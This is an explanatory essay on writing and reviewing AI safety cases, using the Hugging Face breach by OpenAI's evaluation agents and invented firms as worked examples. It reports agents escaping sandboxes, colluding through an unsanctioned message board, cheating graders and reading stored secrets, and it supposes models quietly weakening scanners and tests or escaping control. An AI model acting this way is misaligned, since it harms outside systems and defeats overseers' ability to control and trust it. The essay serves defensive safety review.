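# How AI safety cases can test the safeguards a developer relies on

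## What a safety case is and what it takes on trust

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, and companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to write them too. An AI developer's case usually relies on the developer's own monitoring software, its tests of the model, and the employees who read the alerts. Readers of the case often have to trust that these work, but in July 2026 several of them failed at one of the largest developers.

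That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, writing and executing code over long stretches with nobody directing each step. OpenAI had put them in sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers) without direct internet access. The agents got out, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate sandboxes and all using a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, investigated the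 incident with METR; both organisations study the risks of advanced AI.

OpenAI relied most on isolation. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". OpenAI's longer August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), added that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Those tests had not shown that the sandbox would hold against a model that could discover previously unknown flaws, and the agents got out through such flaws.

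Monitoring should have caught the break-in that isolation failed to prevent. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it reasons before acting. It used them on many of its large training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, beyond those tests, monitoring also did not cover every run in which a model had tools, such as the ability to execute code. Monitoring would probably have helped, since a later replay of the incident through newer monitors set off an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that keep its released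 models from carrying out attacks, to measure the models' full ability.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced it to the message board, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents.

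### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position had to write a safety case before starting such a test. An invented, much shortened version might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Running this cybersecurity test on this model will not harm any system outside the sandbox. |
| Argument | The model cannot leave the sandbox. If it does leave, the monitor will raise an alert, and the staff on call will stop the run before the model reaches anyone else's systems. |
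| Evidence | A report by security engineers who tried to break out of the sandbox and failed; the monitor's results on staged escapes; the on-call rota. |

The first row holds the top-level claim, the single statement about safety that the case must establish. The argument explains why the evidence, such as test results, is relevant and sufficient to support that claim.

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, including software, procedures and people. The three safeguards in this case are the sandbox, the monitor and the staff on call.

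A reviewer would go through the table looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, the monitor might not run on tests of this kind, or the model might be better at finding flaws than the engineers were. The rota is evidence that somebody is on duty, but not that the person will stop the run when the alert comes. All three doubts would have been justified at OpenAI last summer.

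*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope means the conditions under which the argument is valid, for example one version of the model behind one set of safeguards. The objectives must concern outcomes, so a developer who shows that it followed a design standard or used the best available tests must also explain why this implies that the system is safe enough. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

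Buhl and colleagues also sketch a case for a chatbot-like model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. The developer makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. To support it, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, sets a red line for each, and offers test results and reports from external red-teamers (people hired to attack the model) as evidence that the model stays below every line. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound.

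In the sketch, an AI assistant watches what users do and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The scope describes this monitoring as part of the system, and the assumptions cover how well the safeguards work. That is reasonable, because a case has to start from some assumptions, but it matters to reviewers because a developer can then rely on a safeguard in the argument without having to prove that it works.

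### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, and Britain's railways adopted them in the 1990s. According to Buhl and colleagues, companies in these industries had traditionally proved a design safe by following detailed rules about the product. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s put that approach in doubt. Critics argued that a company could follow every rule without having to think through the safety of its whole system. Under the safety case approach, the company had to do that thinking itself and explain why its plant was safe. The practice later spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars.

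Some engineers argue that adequate safety cases are so hard to write and review that attempts usually produce false assurance. There is little empirical evidence either way, and Buhl and colleagues point out that such evidence is hard to produce when the relevant accidents are rare. Most practitioners think safety cases work, which is some evidence that they do, but it is weaker because practitioners write the cases themselves.

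By 2024 academics, governments and developers were discussing safety cases for AI. Sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before an international summit in 2025, and four had done so when Buhl and colleagues wrote. A safety framework is a company-wide plan for measuring and limiting the risks from its models. A safety case concerns a single system, and it has to show more than that the company followed its plan, since the plan may be inadequate. For example, if the framework treats a model below some threshold as harmless, the safety case has to justify the threshold.

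Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to release the model. OpenAI took up the idea later. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, two months after the break-in, OpenAI described safety cases as something to build towards. It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

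Developers also publish risk reports, which are their own assessments of the risk from their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes them, and METR has reviewed some. A risk report often works as a safety case under another name, because it presents evidence and an argument that the risk is low enough. A reviewer can analyze it in the same way.

### Threats from outside and weaknesses inside

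Much of the harm a safety case deals with would come from outsiders, such as a thief who copies the model or a user who wants help with a weapon. The developer defends against them with its own monitors, tests and staff, any of which can fail with no outsider involved. A monitor can miss what it should have flagged, a test can give a misleading result, and a reviewer can approve work without reading it.

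Such internal weaknesses determine whether the defences against outsiders work. OpenAI ran its July evaluations partly to find out which safeguards its models would need on release. Most of the agents on the message board had cheated to get the expected answer, and OpenAI's grading software did not check how agents got it. Inflated scores make a model look more skilled than it is, so the developer may add more protection than it needs. It is worse if a test wrongly indicates that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, because the developer then has no reason to add a filter for weapons questions, and the first capable misuser who asks will get an answer without having to defeat any safeguard.

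The July incident also contains a more direct example. After an internal barrier failed during a test, the agents loose in OpenAI's own network read 956 stored secrets. Axios reports that these included credentials for the sensors of the cybersecurity monitoring tool OpenAI uses to spot intruders. The failure therefore exposed part of the company's protection against other intruders.

Whether an incident counts as an outside attack or as model misbehavior can depend on who is looking. For Hugging Face, this was an attack from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* recounts that OpenAI also first understood it primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks. No thief or misuser had directed the agents to attack Hugging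 Face, so a safety case that considered only hostile outsiders would not have covered this incident.

### Five grades of verification

A safeguard is unverified if the safety case relies on it without evidence that it works in the conditions where it is needed. Because evidence varies in strength, it helps to sort safeguards into five grades.

| Grade | What stands behind the safeguard |
|---|---|
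| Assumed | The case needs it to work, and nobody has given a reason to think that it does. |
| Asserted by the owner | The developer states that it works and shows no evidence. |
| Tested by the owner | The developer has tried it and reports the result. |
| Tested by others | People outside the developer have tried it, with enough access to know what they were testing. |
| Shown in operation | It has met the real event it exists to stop or detect, and it worked. |

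OpenAI seems to have assumed that its agents were separated from each other. In many of its training environments, it had not enabled communication between agents, but they found ways to communicate anyway. Leaving that feature off keeps agents separate only if nothing else in the system lets them communicate, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone had checked this.

People inside a company can easily tell whether a safeguard's owner has tested it or only asserted that it works, but this is much harder for outsiders. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, observes that when a developer publishes a safety case and invites auditors, no outsider can confirm that the system being inspected is the one in use, or that the test record is complete. A reported test may therefore be worth little more than an assertion to the public. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies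 strengthen internal safety evaluations*, found that testing still largely remains within the companies that develop the models.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, which is much more than outsiders usually get. Still, this grade applies only to the part of a safeguard that the outsiders examined. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window excluded the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. The public therefore has an independent report on how the agents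 behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled the early warnings.

A safeguard's success in operation can be strong evidence, because nobody staged the event. In September 2026 another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training, and this time, Business Today reports, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is a single event, and the account comes from OpenAI. It also doesn't show how many other events the monitor missed, since a missed event produces no alert. A long record of success can also mislead, because a sandbox that has contained weaker models for years may be useless against the next one.

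Any safeguard in the first two grades is unverified. Whether a safeguard in the other three is verified depends on how closely the conditions of the test, or of the past success, match those in which it will have to work. OpenAI's sandbox had reached the third grade before July. But it was still unverified, because the case for running those evaluations depended on the sandbox holding against models that could find new flaws, and the earlier tests had not shown that it would. OpenAI now says that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

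### When the developer writes its own case

The developer usually writes the safety case and also wants to go ahead. *Lessons from External Review* cites two dangers in this, confirmation bias and conflicting incentives, as a reason for outside review. Both could plausibly distort AI safety cases, but the paper does not measure them, so how much they do so in practice is an open question.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give that evidence too much weight. Safety cases are prone to it because the author starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough, then collects evidence to support it. When a test of the monitor goes well, the author records the result and moves on, but when a test goes badly, the author has a reason to ask whether it was fair, and may find that it wasn't and run another. Each of these steps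 can be honest and sensible, but together they subject favourable results to less scrutiny than unfavourable ones. The author also knows how each safeguard is supposed to work, which makes it harder to imagine it failing.

A developer also has an incentive to overlook serious defeaters in its own safety case, because doing so avoids, at least for a while, the expense and delay of addressing them. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development* that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also paused part of its training for two weeks and says that stricter security requirements delayed its research at great cost. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. No court had ruled on the allegation at the time of the report.

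There are good arguments for relying on developers to write their own safety cases. Developers know their systems better than anyone, and Buhl and colleagues count it as an advantage of safety cases that they draw on this expertise. An outsider starting from nothing would write a worse case. Developers also have reasons to fear an accident: the Hugging Face incident brought OpenAI a subpoena from Alabama as well as the suit in California. OpenAI did publish that its monitors had not been running and that its staff had missed early signals, but only after the break-in, when Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. A safety case has to bring out such facts beforehand, while the project is on schedule and nothing has visibly gone wrong, which is when the developer has least reason to look for them. When six outside reviewers worked on Google DeepMind's case for about one day a week over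 three months, they raised new concerns serious enough to affect what the case could be used to decide.

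## Listing everything the case depends on

A safety case can rely on a safeguard without mentioning it, and nobody will test a safeguard that isn't written down. The author or reviewer therefore starts by listing the safeguards, in four steps. They specify exactly what the case claims, draw the system and the organisation around it, trace the routes by which the system could cause harm, and write down every safeguard that must work on each route.

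### Fixing the claim

The top-level claim determines what belongs on the list, so it has to be exact. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a reviewer needs to know which decision the case supports, what harm it rules out, for which system, in what surroundings and for how long. Google DeepMind's case left much of this open. Its top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm, but it gave no threshold for "severe", so the reviewers set their own, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search, and the safeguards to list would be very different in each setting. The case was also supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors within four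 months, although the developer would spend those months improving some of the abilities that the model had to lack for the case to hold.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact claim for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its robot software. The claim sets a maximum probability that the agent will cause unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Harm counts over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, so a death caused by one of the robots two years later would still count.

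RobotCorp's claim also depends on the configuration, which is the model version, the agent's permissions and the scaffold (the software that lets the model work as an agent). If any of these changes, the agent may still propose code but can't merge it into the company's codebase until RobotCorp repeats its tests.

A second example is Larkfield, an invented AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent built on the company's newest model. The agent works on Larkfield's products and internal tools, including the software that monitors the agent. Larkfield claims that, for three months from 1 September, the agent in its current configuration is very unlikely to make a change that injures anyone or costs more than $10 million. As in the RobotCorp example, the claim also covers harm that happens after the three months if the agent made the change during them.

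### Drawing the system and the people around it

A diagram of the model alone would leave out most of what Larkfield relies on. Google DeepMind tested only the language model, but *Lessons from External Review* diagrams a realistic internal deployment in which the language model is one of 11 components. The others include the agent's memory, the gateway through which it uses tools, the access controls, the monitors, and the people who assign and approve work. These components can change what the model is able to do. For example, by reading stored notes from earlier tasks, the model can learn how the company's systems are laid out, which it would not have known when the developer tested it by itself.

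A list of components still doesn't show who can stop what, so safety engineers draw a control structure, a diagram from a method called STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis). Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains the method mostly with examples from aviation. The analyst first names the losses the people concerned want to avoid, then the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. At Larkfield, one loss is serious damage to a customer, and one hazard is harmful code running in a product.

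In the diagram, each controller sits above whatever it controls. Downward arrows are control actions, such as commands, and upward arrows are feedback. Every controller also has a process model, which is the set of beliefs about the thing it controls that it uses to choose commands. A pilot who believes that a climbing aircraft is descending may give a dangerous command even though every part of the aircraft works. One controller can control another, as an aircraft's crew controls its automation.

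Larkfield's control structure, written out as a table, has four controllers.

| Controller | Controls | By | On the feedback of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Monitor and on-call responder | Setting the alert threshold and the rules for stopping | A monthly summary of alerts |
| On-call responder | Agent | The stop button | Alerts from the monitor |
| Engineer | Agent | Giving tasks, approving code | The agent's code and its explanation of the code |
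| Agent | Codebase | Submitting changes | Test results and error messages |

The table shows some weaknesses. The monitor only supplies feedback, so it can't stop anything unless the responder acts. The head of safety sets the alert threshold but hears about alerts only once a month, so a bad threshold could stay in place for weeks. The engineer judges the agent's code partly by the agent's own description of it.

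The arrows in the diagram show only that a channel exists. The *STPA Handbook* stresses that they do not mean anyone obeys a command or that feedback arrives when needed. The case depends on both happening, so each arrow belongs on the list.

Sometimes the analyst can't find a controller. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at a typical AI developer, which they reconstructed from companies' published documents and from regulation. Those sources described several important jobs without naming anyone to do them, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting the AI. They named someone who could expand the AI's use before an audit but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues don't conclude that these jobs go undone, because a company may have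 people for them without saying so. Someone writing a case inside a company can ask who does each job. If there is no answer, they can list the job as a safeguard that the case merely assumes.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst then asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. Thomas (2013) lists four ways: the controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe command, give a safe command too early or too late, or end a safe command too soon or continue it too long. Larkfield's responder could make all four errors with the stop button.

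| Type | What happens at Larkfield | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is copying access keys, and the responder lets it continue | The monitor did not read that session, or the responder took the alert for a false alarm |
| Unsafe when given | The responder stops the agent halfway through an update to the login system, which leaves accounts open | The alert does not show what the agent was working on |
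| Too late | The responder stops the agent after its code has reached customers | The alert waited in a queue, or the responder needed a manager's approval |
| Ended too soon | The responder restarts the agent while the keys it copied still work | Nobody told the responder about the keys |

OpenAI's on-call staff made the first type of mistake in June, when they let the evaluation continue despite an alert. They had already seen the alert, so a more sensitive monitor would have helped only if it had also changed how they understood what they saw.

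Carlucci and colleagues single out a late stop, in which the safety team orders a "Kill Instance" after the AI has produced something dangerous. One cause is that the alert is slow to reach the people who need it. Another is that people see the need to act but the company's decision procedure takes too long. No component has to break in either case, so a reviewer who tested the monitor, the responder and the button separately could pass all of them and still miss the problem.

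The reviewer therefore has to time the whole loop, from the agent's action to the moment it is stopped. Suppose Larkfield's monitor raises an alert within five minutes and the responder presses the button within another 15. The agent then has up to 20 minutes, enough to delete data or copy keys. If approved code goes live after ten minutes, it will be running before anyone stops the agent. Unless Larkfield shortens the loop or holds the code back for longer, its case can't claim that the monitor keeps harmful code out of its products.

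Real companies have this problem too. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, Anthropic and OpenAI both described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has finished, so a warning could arrive after the code was already in the codebase. OpenAI's monitoring has since flagged at least one incident within 15 minutes.

STPA depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. It makes sense for two people to draw the system separately and compare the results, because an item that only one of them included may be missing from the case. STPA can be used before a system exists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also describes benefits for systems already in use, such as revealing causes of loss that still need a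 safeguard.

### Tracing the routes to harm

Once the system is drawn, the analyst can trace each route from normal operation to a loss. On a direct route, the AI causes the harm itself or helps a person cause it. In one example from *Lessons from External Review*, a misaligned model learns about its surroundings over many ordinary tasks. It then combines steps that each look harmless, such as reading files and changing settings, until it has privileged access. It could then switch off safety filters or copy itself to a computer outside the company. A direct route can also start with a mistake, such as a faulty update to software that millions of people use.

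A precursor route first weakens the developer's defences and leads to harm later, possibly through a different, more capable model. These routes are easy to leave out of a safety case because nothing visibly goes wrong in the meantime.

A misaligned model could open such a route because developers use AI to build the systems meant to control AI. Suppose an engineer asks the model to tidy up a security scanner for code, and the model adds a rule that makes the scanner skip certain folders. Or suppose it slightly lowers the pass mark in a safety test. Either change is small enough to get through review, and the software still appears to work. Months later, the company relies on the weakened scanner or test to decide whether the next model is safe.

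Staff can open a precursor route even when the model is entirely well behaved. They start by giving it low-risk work such as documentation. When it does this well, they give it harder tasks and check less of its work. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand the software well enough to notice problems. The company's procedures may still require human approval, but the reviewer has little basis for refusing.

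The reviewers rated the plausibility of deliberate weakening by a model as low to moderate, but rising. They rated growing over-reliance as highly plausible wherever a company lacks strong oversight. These ratings are a small team's judgement, not measurements. The over-reliance rating is better supported, because organisations in other industries have drifted into over-reliance, including some that took safety seriously.

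Carlucci and colleagues describe how the drift could happen without anyone making an obviously bad decision. They use FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to look for ways that normal variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result. Over several months, a company grants a few exceptions to the agent's permissions, removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps its review rules unchanged while the amount of code doubles. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them are made under the same pressures and reduce safety. A reviewer who counted the permissions, the monitor and the code review as separate layers of protection would not notice that they were weakening together.

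A change of model can have the same effect immediately if the company tuned its monitor to the old one. The agent's own code can also cause drift, because reviewers gradually come to use it as their standard for what looks normal. Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from published documents and haven't confirmed that any of them occurs at a real developer. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it can't cover a model that is working against the controls.

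### Building the dependency register

The safeguards found on these routes go into a dependency register, a table of everything the case relies on. The register grades how well each item has been verified, from "assumed" up to "shown in operation". Larkfield's register on 1 September might look like this.

| Safeguard | What the case claims of it | Evidence | Grade | Who checked, and when | What becomes false if it fails |
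|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent cannot reach live systems or the internet | Engineers and the previous model tried to break out and failed | Tested by the owner | Security team, March | The agent can affect products only by submitting code |
| Skill test | The agent cannot find unknown flaws in the sandbox | A report on the current model | Tested by others | Outside evaluator, August | The March test of the sandbox still applies |
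| Code review | An engineer stops harmful code before it goes live | Company policy requires approval | Asserted by the owner | Nobody | Harmful code stays out of products |
| Write protection | The agent cannot alter the sandbox, the monitor or the review rules | None | Assumed | Nobody | The safeguards are still as they were when tested |
| Monitor | It reads every session and raises an alert within 5 minutes | It caught most of 200 staged incidents | Tested by the owner | Monitoring team, June | The responder will hear of a harmful action |
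| On-call responder | The responder stops the agent within 15 minutes of a serious alert | A rota and a written procedure | Asserted by the owner | Nobody | Somebody acts on the alert |
| Stop button | It ends all sessions and cancels the agent's access keys | It ended one session | Tested by the owner | Platform team, January | The agent stops when the responder wants it to |
| Backups | Larkfield can restore its own code within a day | Staff restored a folder that an agent had deleted | Shown in operation | Platform team, May | Damage to Larkfield's own code is cheap to repair |

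The author should take the second column from the wording of the case and the third from the test records, because the two often don't match. According to the case, the stop button ends all sessions and cancels the agent's keys, but the January test ended only one session and cancelled no keys. Similarly, the staff who restored one folder have not shown that they could restore the entire codebase.

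The write protection is on the list only because the analyst traced the precursor routes. The agent works on the monitoring software, so the June result means little if the agent can change the monitor without anyone knowing. The write protection does not stop an agent from breaking into a live system or submitting harmful code, and Larkfield's engineers may never have thought of it as a safeguard.

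Over-reliance can make the code review worse even if the policy stays the same, because engineers have more code to read and more trust in the agent that wrote it. The amount of agent code per reviewer and the results of occasional careful re-checks would therefore be useful evidence to add.

### Picking out the critical dependencies

A dependency is critical if its failure would make the top-level claim false or leave it unsupported. To find critical dependencies, the author crosses out one row at a time, as if that safeguard had failed, and follows each route again to see whether the rest of the case still supports the claim.

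If Larkfield crosses out the code review, harmful code goes live ten minutes after the agent submits it, while the monitor and responder may need 20 minutes to stop the agent. Nothing else prevents the harm, so the code review is critical. The sandbox is critical for a similar reason, since an agent on a live system could do serious damage before anyone pressed the button. The skill test is also critical, although it doesn't block anything itself. Without it, Larkfield knows only that the sandbox held against a weaker model in March. OpenAI was in much the same position before July. Crossing out the write protection casts doubt on several other rows.

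As long as the sandbox and the code review work, the agent can't get harmful code into a product even if the monitor, the responder or the stop button fails, so those three seem less important. But nobody has tested the code review. Larkfield should therefore go through the register again with every unverified safeguard crossed out, because a safeguard listed as a backup may be the only one that works. Without the code review, the monitor and the stop button become critical too, because they help determine how long harmful code stays live.

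Larkfield should begin with the write protection and the code review, the rows that are both critical and unverified. The write protection may take only an afternoon to check, because an engineer can log in with the agent's permissions and try to edit the monitor. Testing the code review takes longer, since someone has to plant harmful changes and see how many the engineers catch. Larkfield can leave the backups until later, because they matter only after another safeguard has failed.

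Crossing out one row at a time is a good way to start, because it is quick and shows the author which tests to run first. But it leaves out cases where one cause disables several safeguards together.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues went through much of this process for RobotCorp over 12 weeks, with team members playing the company's safety expert and its decision-maker. They had hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case as part of their own. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer does not share. If the argument held at RobotCorp, the agent could not sabotage the robots' code on purpose.

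When the team examined what the argument relied on, they found it assumed that a company's oversight of its human employees would work equally well on an AI. RobotCorp was going to get the model from Google but not Google's oversight. Nobody had quantified the assumption either, and no measurement could have disproved it. The team withdrew it from the argument but kept it in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could see what had changed.

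They replace it with a claim that RobotCorp can test: its review process will catch at least a stated share of the harmful changes that testers plant in the code, without raising more false alarms than the developers can handle. The process must do this against an adversary that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows how the review works, and can spread an attack over many small changes. RobotCorp therefore can't count on a reviewer outwitting the agent. It checks every change instead of a sample, runs the checks on machines that the agent can't alter, and looks at the agent's changes together as well as one by one. Two people review anything that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of its code.

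For each of these controls, Barrett and colleagues list the tests that would support it and mark the results as still "to be gathered". All of the controls would sit in the lowest two grades of a dependency register. The team therefore changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building and testing the controls. The trial provides no evidence that the controls work, but it does suggest that listing dependencies can reveal, before the company commits itself, that a case isn't ready.

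The new case also relied on taking the agent down if RobotCorp confirmed that it was scheming. The team found three challenges with the timing of this safeguard, which had at first seemed strong.

Detection takes time, and the agent's code could reach a robot before anyone notices a problem. RobotCorp therefore blocks every change until it has passed the checks. If someone finds a problem later, RobotCorp withdraws everything the agent has written since the last version known to be clean. The harmful code would still be in use between the merge and the withdrawal, and the safety case records that gap.

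The agent might also become more capable during the three months the claim covers. To address this, the team relied on the rule that any configuration change suspends the agent's right to merge code. That should work as long as RobotCorp learns of every change, including any its supplier makes.

Suspending the agent does not affect robots that customers already own, and this challenge has the weakest answer. RobotCorp would audit every released version that contains the agent's code and recall products if necessary. Until then, it would depend on physical limits built into the robots, which work regardless of what the software does. Barrett and colleagues accept that some risk remains and leave it in the case to be assessed.

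They also found that an agent inside a company could interfere with the safety case. It can describe a code change in a way that steers the reviewer's attention away from a problem. The tests it writes may be used as evidence that its own code is safe, and if it helps build several checking tools, they may all miss the same faults. It could even help draft the case and leave out a hazard. RobotCorp's rules exclude the agent from the safety case and the decision, but at the time of the trial this was only a policy, so a violation might have gone unnoticed.

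To deal with this, Barrett and colleagues give no weight to anything the agent produced unless someone has confirmed it independently. They propose listing all such material with the check that confirms each item. Larkfield could do the same by recording in its register who or what produced each piece of evidence. For example, if its agent wrote the program that scored the monitor on the 200 staged incidents, the monitoring team would have to rescore the monitor with a program the agent had never touched.

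## Looking for the ways the argument could fail

A dependency register lists what a safety case relies on and how well each item has been tested. But even accurate test results can fail to support the author's conclusion, as happened with OpenAI's tests of its sandbox.

To find problems in advance, a reviewer asks what could make each claim in the case false even if all the evidence for it is true. Each answer is a defeater, which the reviewer records beside the claim. The author may be able to resolve it by showing that the doubt is mistaken or by fixing the system. Otherwise the author has to narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or leave it in the case as a residual doubt, which is a defeater that someone has assessed and openly accepted.

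### Three kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. A rebutting defeater, such as a counterexample, is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim by describing circumstances in which the evidence is true but the claim may be false.

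Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the claim. If Tweety is a bat, that undermines the evidence, but the conclusion is probably still true because bats can fly. If Tweety is a chick, that undercuts the inference, because Tweety is a bird of a kind that flies but is still too young to do so.

The distinction is useful because each kind calls for a different response. A rebutting defeater usually means that something is wrong with the system. An undermining defeater may only mean that someone has to repeat a test properly. An undercutting defeater requires a different test or a weaker claim, because repeating the same test won't resolve it. Undercutting defeaters are also easy to miss, because every document in the file can be correct.

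### A worked example

Larkfield, the fictional developer with a coding agent, claims that the agent cannot reach live systems or the internet from its sandbox. Its main evidence is a report from March, when security engineers and the company's previous model tried to break out and failed. A reviewer assumes that the report is accurate and thinks of four ways the claim could still be wrong.

| Doubt | Kind | What Larkfield does | Result |
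|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox downloads software through a server that is online, so the agent can already reach the internet | Rebutting | An engineer sends a request through the server and gets a reply from outside | The doubt is correct, and Larkfield fixes the sandbox |
| Someone has changed the sandbox since March, so the report describes a different one | Undermining | Staff compare the current settings with those from March | The doubt is mistaken |
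| The current model may find flaws that the engineers and the older model missed | Undercutting | Fifty copies of the current model try to break out for two weeks and fail | Larkfield narrows the claim |
| The processors may have a flaw that nobody has discovered | Undercutting | Nothing practical | Larkfield accepts a residual doubt |

The engineers missed the download server in March because they were looking for ways to break out of the sandbox, and the server was a connection the sandbox was supposed to have. Larkfield replaces the server with a fixed, offline collection of software, then repeats the check.

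The second doubt takes two rounds of checking. Staff look up the March settings in a log and find no changes. The reviewer objects that the agent might be able to edit the log, since nobody has tested the write protection. Staff then compare the current settings with a backup copy that has been offline since March, and the two match.

Larkfield thought it had dealt with the third doubt because an outside evaluator reported in August that the current model could not find unknown flaws in the sandbox. But the evaluator had only three days with the model and Larkfield's own trial lasted only two weeks, while the agent will work for three months. Larkfield therefore limits each session to one week, wipes the sandbox and the agent's notes afterwards, and claims only that the agent is very unlikely to escape during a single session.

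The evidence fits the narrower claim much better, but the rest of the case has to change too. The top-level claim covers hundreds of sessions over three months, so a small chance of escape in each session could add up. The case now depends more on the monitor catching an escape, and Larkfield has to test the monitor sooner than it had planned.

For the processor flaw, the head of safety writes down why Larkfield accepts the doubt, how bad an escape of this kind would be, and what would reopen the question, such as a warning from the manufacturer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity for every defeater. The record matters most when an author dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer must be able to check the reasons. The paper also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. An author could list a dozen weak doubts and refute them all,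 which would make the case look much better tested than it is.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. New defeaters can appear once the system is in use, and the authors then need a quick way to investigate them, starting with the most significant.

### Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

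Two methods make this kind of challenge systematic. Goodenough and his co-authors developed one of them, eliminative argumentation, which they first called eliminative induction. They took the idea from Francis Bacon, who thought a claim was justified only to the extent that people had eliminated the reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test increases confidence only if someone can name the doubt it removes.

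The main example in Goodenough and colleagues' paper is a medical device with a keypad whose markings are supposed to be unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and logs show no user errors. The paper then lists six doubts about this evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design or followed a poor procedure. The logs may be inaccurate, or the trial may have been too small to include every situation where the markings could confuse someone. The argument eliminates those four doubts. Nobody has addressed the other two, that the test users or the conditions of use may have been unusual. Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, or "four out of six".

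The score only counts resolved doubts, so resolving four of six doesn't mean the claim has a two-thirds probability of being true. One of the remaining two could be serious enough to invalidate it. An author could also improve the score by adding doubts that are easy to resolve. Goodenough and colleagues care mainly about which doubts remain, because a decision-maker can then ask whether those are worth more work. The list of possible doubts is in principle endless, so people have to stop when they can't think of another credible one.

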